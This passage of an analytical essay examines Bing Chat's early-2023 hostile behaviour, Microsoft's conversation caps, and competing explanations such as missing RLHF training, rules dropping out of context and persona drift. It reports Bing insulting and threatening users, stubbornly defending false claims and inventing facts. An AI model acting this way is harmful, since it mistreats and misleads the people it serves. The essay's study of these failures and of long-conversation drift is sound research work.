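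Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had the conversation on the night of Valentine's Day, the night before Willison published, so Willison's post did not lead to Roose's column. Roose had been seeing screenshots of other people's chats, the same material Willison was responding to, and wanted to try it himself.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the nearest thing to an inside account of the decision in a March interview with *60 Minutes*. In the transcript, CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, he says that Bing "jumped the guardrails" after someone had prompted it for two hours, and that this was no longer possible by the next evening. The fixes he described included limits on the number of questions and the length of conversations. The two hours match Roose's chat, and the next evening matches the day after his column. Smith did not name Roose, though the interviewer,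 Lesley Stahl, had brought him up and added that there were others.

Smith's version is also too simple. In a post on 15 February, before Roose's column came out, Microsoft had already described the problem with long sessions and said it was considering a tool for restarting them. The column may have led the company to impose a limit at once instead. Microsoft's post mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions", which may have included Roose's from the night before but evidently weren't all his. When Microsoft explained the caps a week later, it attributed them to "a handful of cases" in which long chats had confused the model.

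Roose's own newspaper, The New York Times, jokingly gave him all the credit for the changes in the title of a podcast episode, *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230*. The episode notes are more cautious, placing the changes after Bing's unsettling behaviour "with some users".

Other reporters had published alarming conversations by then. Fortune (2023) repeated one from the Washington Post, in which Bing said it felt "betrayed and angry" when it learned it was talking to a journalist. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) interpreted the caps as a response to growing criticism across the press and social media. That was an outsider's inference, but it fits Microsoft's "handful of cases" better than an account that credits one person.

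Less evidence connects the caps to Willison. Microsoft's press office gave Fox Business a statement for its story about the post and Musk's tweet, so the company almost certainly knew of both. The statement listed conversation length among the possible reasons for odd answers but did not address any of the transcripts. On 15 February the Bing team thanked people for "writing and blogging about your experience", but it named nobody, and Willison had not used Bing Chat. Ben Thompson, who had spent hours with it, fits the description better.

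Willison did not claim to have caused the caps. In his update of 17 February, he listed the new rules and said he hoped they would help. The post probably added to the pressure on Microsoft, if only because a million people saw it, including Musk. But Microsoft would probably have imposed the caps without it, because the company had a diagnosis on the day the post appeared and chose a remedy that would not have affected two of Willison's three conversations.

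### The complaint of November 2022

By comparison, hardly anyone read the complaint about Sydney that a user in India had left on Microsoft's public support forum. According to Fortune, the bot had told the user, Deepa Gupta, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023) quotes another of its lines, "I do not need or want your feedback", in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*. Other users added their own experiences to the thread.

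Gupta was not a neutral tester. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened to expose it. Some of the users whose chats made the news in February were arguably not neutral either, but the Reddit user who wanted to see *Avatar* was polite.

The thread attracted wide attention only after the caps were in place. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, found it and passed it to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago*. Microsoft told Digital Trends that lessons from its tests of Sydney had informed the new Bing, but did not say whether anyone had read the complaint.

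Willison suspected that nobody on the relevant teams had seen the thread. The bot's replies included a long fantasy about its creator's secret mission against someone called Sophia, and he thought the thread was too incomprehensible for anyone to escalate. A reader's comment under a post by Marcus also suggests that the teams hadn't seen it. The comment quotes an unnamed person, apparently from the Bing team, who said that Sydney had run for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The thread shows that this was false. If the speaker was sincere, the complaint never reached the people who could have acted on it. But an anonymous quotation in a comment section is weak evidence, and the speaker had an obvious reason to claim ignorance.

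Microsoft made no visible change in response to Gupta, but in February it restricted Bing ten days after the launch. Publicity is the most likely reason for the difference, but not the only one. In November a single user complained about a test in a few markets, whereas by February many people were posting similar conversations with a product that Microsoft was promoting worldwide and planned to open to millions. The comparison makes it more plausible that public attention forced the company to act quickly, but it doesn't show how much of that attention was due to Willison rather than to Roose and everyone else.

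## How the post's explanations and predictions have fared since 2023

### Whether Microsoft skipped RLHF

Willison's first explanation for Bing Chat's strange replies was that Microsoft might not have trained it with RLHF. OpenAI had used RLHF for ChatGPT, which hadn't produced anything like those replies. Willison had assumed Microsoft did the same, but the Sydney document made him wonder whether it had only described the behaviour it wanted in a prompt to a new OpenAI model. He particularly suspected the line asking for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".

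The mechanism is plausible because a model trained only to predict text can continue a chat in any way its training text makes likely, and internet forums are full of people who sulk, threaten and refuse to admit mistakes. RLHF makes such replies less likely in every chat, whereas a heated argument can outweigh a page of instructions at the start. On 19 February Willison (2023) linked to Gwern Branwen's fuller version of the theory. Branwen theorized that Microsoft, hurrying to beat Google, had licensed an advanced model that lacked ChatGPT's RLHF because OpenAI would not share its years of user feedback.

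The model's identity became public on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. GeekWire quoted Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft, who told users of the preview that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". In a forum's copy of the announcement, *Confirmed*, Mehdi more vaguely calls the preview "an early look at the power of OpenAI's latest model". The difference matters because OpenAI had trained the finished GPT-4 with RLHF, but an early version may have had only some of that training, or none.

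In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI was worried about putting inadequately trained technology into the search engine. This supports the idea that Bing's model was unfinished, but it doesn't identify the missing training as RLHF.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Charles Duhigg's December 2023 New Yorker article on the partnership describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, and calls the method RLHF. The article doesn't make clear how much of this work came before the launch. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote at the start of March 2023 that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" as well as different prompts. So Microsoft was using RLHF within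 about three weeks of the launch, but his remark doesn't show whether it had done so from the beginning.

Microsoft had done more than write a prompt. Its description of its safety work, *The new Bing* (2023, last updated that April), dates the company's first tests of GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022. Testers tried to provoke harmful replies from the bare model and later from Bing itself. Microsoft also built a system in which one chatbot played a user talking to Bing, and GPT-4 then labelled the conversations for harmful content. Separate classifier programs flagged dangerous text so that Bing could withhold it or change the subject. Such a filter can catch instructions for violence and still let through a reply that calls someone a bad user.

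### What the prompt contributed

Parakhin gave better support to Willison's view that the prompt was important. In a tweet that Willison quoted on 24 February, Parakhin announced "Prompt v96" and said the team had "iterated on prompts a lot". The new version would change Bing's tone of voice and relax some constraints, and Microsoft needed it before raising the limit on turns. To Willison, this seemed to confirm that a prompt controlled much of Bing's behaviour. The tweet does show that Microsoft was adjusting Bing's tone through the prompt, but it doesn't rule out that Microsoft also used RLHF.

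It also does not show that one line of the prompt caused Bing's hostility. Bing clearly repeated wording from that line. Late in the argument about *Avatar*, it described itself as "helpful, informative, and engaging" and said it had tried to entertain the user. In Kevin Roose's conversation, which McGregor annotated, Bing answered a question about its rules by repeating most of the line's adjectives in order. But Bing's hostility violated the instruction in the same line to give positive replies and the instruction in the next line to avoid controversy. The prompt therefore supplied some of the words Bing used in the quarrel, but did not obviously cause it.

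A proper test would run the February model many times with the line and many times without it. Nobody outside Microsoft could do that, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published such a comparison. Outsiders may not have had the whole prompt either. Parakhin indicated on Twitter that the real prompt would include sample exchanges for the model to imitate. The leaked list of rules has none, and such examples could have influenced Bing's tone as much as any adjective in the rules.

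No one has confirmed whether the launch model had gone through RLHF. The confirmation that Bing ran on GPT-4 did not prove the theory, but it remains a reasonable guess, and a better one than most people made that week.

### Whether the rules dropped out of long chats

On 17 February, when Microsoft imposed its caps, Willison also suggested that Bing became threatening in long conversations, possibly because its original rules had "scrolled out of the context window". The prompt is the oldest text in a chat, so it could be the first to drop out, and the model would then continue the argument without instructions to be polite or stay on topic.

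Microsoft's April document describes a system that would not fail this way. With each new message, Bing sent the model the message itself, recent conversation history, the prompt (which Microsoft calls the metaprompt) and the top search results. The prompt contained the rules, so the model received them every time and could lose only the older conversation. Bing may have worked differently in February, but the document is the best available evidence, and it counts against Willison's explanation.

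The *Avatar* exchange also counts against Willison's explanation. The messages he printed come to fewer than a thousand words, which is not much text for a GPT-4 model, although the full chat was longer and search results also took up space. Bing was still using words from the rules on turns 10 and 11, and at the end it still offered the suggested replies that the rules required. It could have copied the words from its own earlier messages, and training may have taught it to offer suggestions, but nothing in the conversation looks like the point where the instructions disappeared.

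A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. McGregor asked ChatGPT never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When he then typed "Shave and a haircut...", the start of a familiar musical joke, ChatGPT replied with the forbidden phrase. The instruction was only a message or two back, but the joke made those words overwhelmingly likely to come next. ChatGPT had RLHF, so this example is also a problem for the first theory.

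### Parakhin's and Microsoft's explanations

Parakhin told Willison that a user who kept writing very rude or strange things could confuse the model about "who said what", until it began predicting the user's next message instead of replying. To a language model, a chat is a script with labels for the speakers, and it can write either part. If it mixes up the speakers during a quarrel, the most likely next line is another angry one, which the user sees under Bing's name. Parakhin said elsewhere that Microsoft had discovered the problem late because most people used Bing for only one to three turns.

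For the *Avatar* conversation, this would mean that Bing was repeating the user's insistence. In one exchange that looks very much like this, the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", and Bing answered that it was not wrong and added "Trust me on this one." But Bing was still speaking as itself. It named itself, defended its own record and complained about the user's conduct. Parakhin's looser description, that the model continues the pattern of an argument, fits better than the idea that it was writing the user's lines.

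Microsoft's first-week post said that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a very long chat, and that it could mirror the user's tone. The first explanation fits the end of the argument over the year, when the user asks how to help Bing believe them and Bing returns to the dispute with another list of their failings. Bing also answers flat contradictions such as "no today is 2023" with equally flat ones, which is consistent with mirroring, but it soon becomes much ruder than the user.

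None of these explanations accounts for the original mistake. Bing denied on turn 2 that the film was out, before the chat was long or anyone had been rude. That error makes the later replies easier to understand. Once a transcript contains a confident false statement, it is plausible that the speaker will go on to defend it, and each defence makes another more plausible.

### Later measurements of long conversations

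Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in other models in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once.

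When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction. So the loss came mainly from spreading the information over multiple turns, and two turns were enough to cause a loss. Models tended to guess at a solution before they had the information they needed, and then relied too heavily on that guess.

That resembles Bing's commitment to the wrong year, with the difference that Laban and colleagues were measuring failed tasks and not bad manners.

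*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, is more relevant to the question of tone. They had three openly available models play hundreds of characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity differed mainly by how far the character was from the ordinary helpful assistant, so they could track a model's position on that scale during a chat. Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but drifted away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to produce bizarre or harmful replies.

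Yaosio's questions about Bing's memory belong to the second group, and von Hagen's questions about its rules fit there more loosely. The *Avatar* dispute doesn't, at least until the user asked Bing why it sounded aggressive. The study therefore supports Microsoft's filter on talk about Bing itself more than it supports the cap on turns. It can't show what happened inside Bing in 2023. But the models it tested had already been trained to act as assistants, so a chatbot can drift out of character even if its developers didn't skip that training.

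### Whether a language model could run a reliable search engine

The post's prediction was about accuracy, which Willison cared about more than Bing's tone. He argued that making things up was fundamental to how a language model works, not a bug that engineers could soon fix. He suspected that reliable AI search would need another set of models, with a real understanding of how facts fit together, alongside the language model. He thought these might arrive the next month or take ten years, a range so wide that it would be hard to prove wrong.

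Early evidence supported Willison. On 18 February he linked to a test by Nick Diakopoulos, a professor of computational journalism, of how Bing answered questions about the news. According to Willison's summary, Bing answered confidently but made important errors, such as dating a train derailment in Ohio to 9 February instead of 3 February. In April, Microsoft warned that answers unsupported by the search results might be more common for calculations, company earnings and precise dates. Those categories cover Bing's invented Gap figures and its error about the release of *Avatar*.

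By then Willison had used Bing himself and liked it. On 24 February he described himself as "cautiously optimistic" that it could be good enough to be useful. He had asked it who would win a debate on AI ethics between him and Andy Baio, another programmer and blogger. Bing found their joint work on the images used to train an image generator, summarised it well and suggested that they might mostly agree. It also listed a question that he didn't think either of them had raised.

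He could catch that mistake because it was about him. He wondered how many others he had missed, and whether he already remembered some small made-up detail as fact. He was also uncomfortable with the position that the technology was safe for him but too dangerous for ordinary people, and he wanted research on how quickly people learn to distrust it.

Parakhin described an engineering trade-off. The tendency that made Bing creative also made it invent things, but suppressing it produced a dull bot that kept answering "I don't know" or only read out the search results, sometimes wrongly. Even copying the results accurately would not have prevented every error, because the sources could be wrong. In March 2023 the journalist James Vincent reported that Bing had wrongly said Google's Bard had been shut down. Bing's source was an article about a tweet in which Bard had made the same claim, based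 on a joke on Hacker News.

Willison had been optimistic about AI search, but that spring he called using tools like ChatGPT as a search engine one of the most pervasive mistakes he saw. In his 2024 notes for a public conversation with Benj Edwards, he looked back at Bing's manipulative behaviour but gave no new view on AI search.

Willison changed his mind about using chatbots as search engines in 2025. In April he praised the search abilities of o3, an OpenAI model that used Bing's index, and in September he called the newer GPT-5 "shockingly good at search". He wrote that warning people not to use chatbots as search engines had been great advice for years, "until it wasn't". GPT-5 took just over a minute to identify a building in Reading from a poor photo taken through a train window. It consulted Starbucks's allergen guide to find out whether the company sold cake pops in Britain. It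 also failed at times. For example, it offered to place some restaurant vaults in Exeter on a map but produced a scatter plot with no map underneath.

Willison credited GPT-5's combination of search and reasoning, which let it search, work through the results and search again before answering. The Sydney document had allowed Bing three searches a turn, but the early 2023 model had no comparable training in checking a result and following it up. Willison was right that the 2023 approach was inadequate, but wrong to expect that the improvement would come from separate models for understanding facts. GPT-5 was still a language model, and OpenAI had not added such models.

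His examples are also weak evidence of reliability, because he chose the questions, most of them low-stakes, and did not count errors across a fixed set. In 2023 he worried about the mistakes he had failed to spot, and that worry applies just as much to a tool that sounds more competent.

A larger test from the same year had much worse results. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The broadcasters collected the answers from the free versions in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 came out. The results show what many people were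 getting from AI search more than two years after Bing's launch, but they don't contradict Willison's experience with a slower, more capable model.
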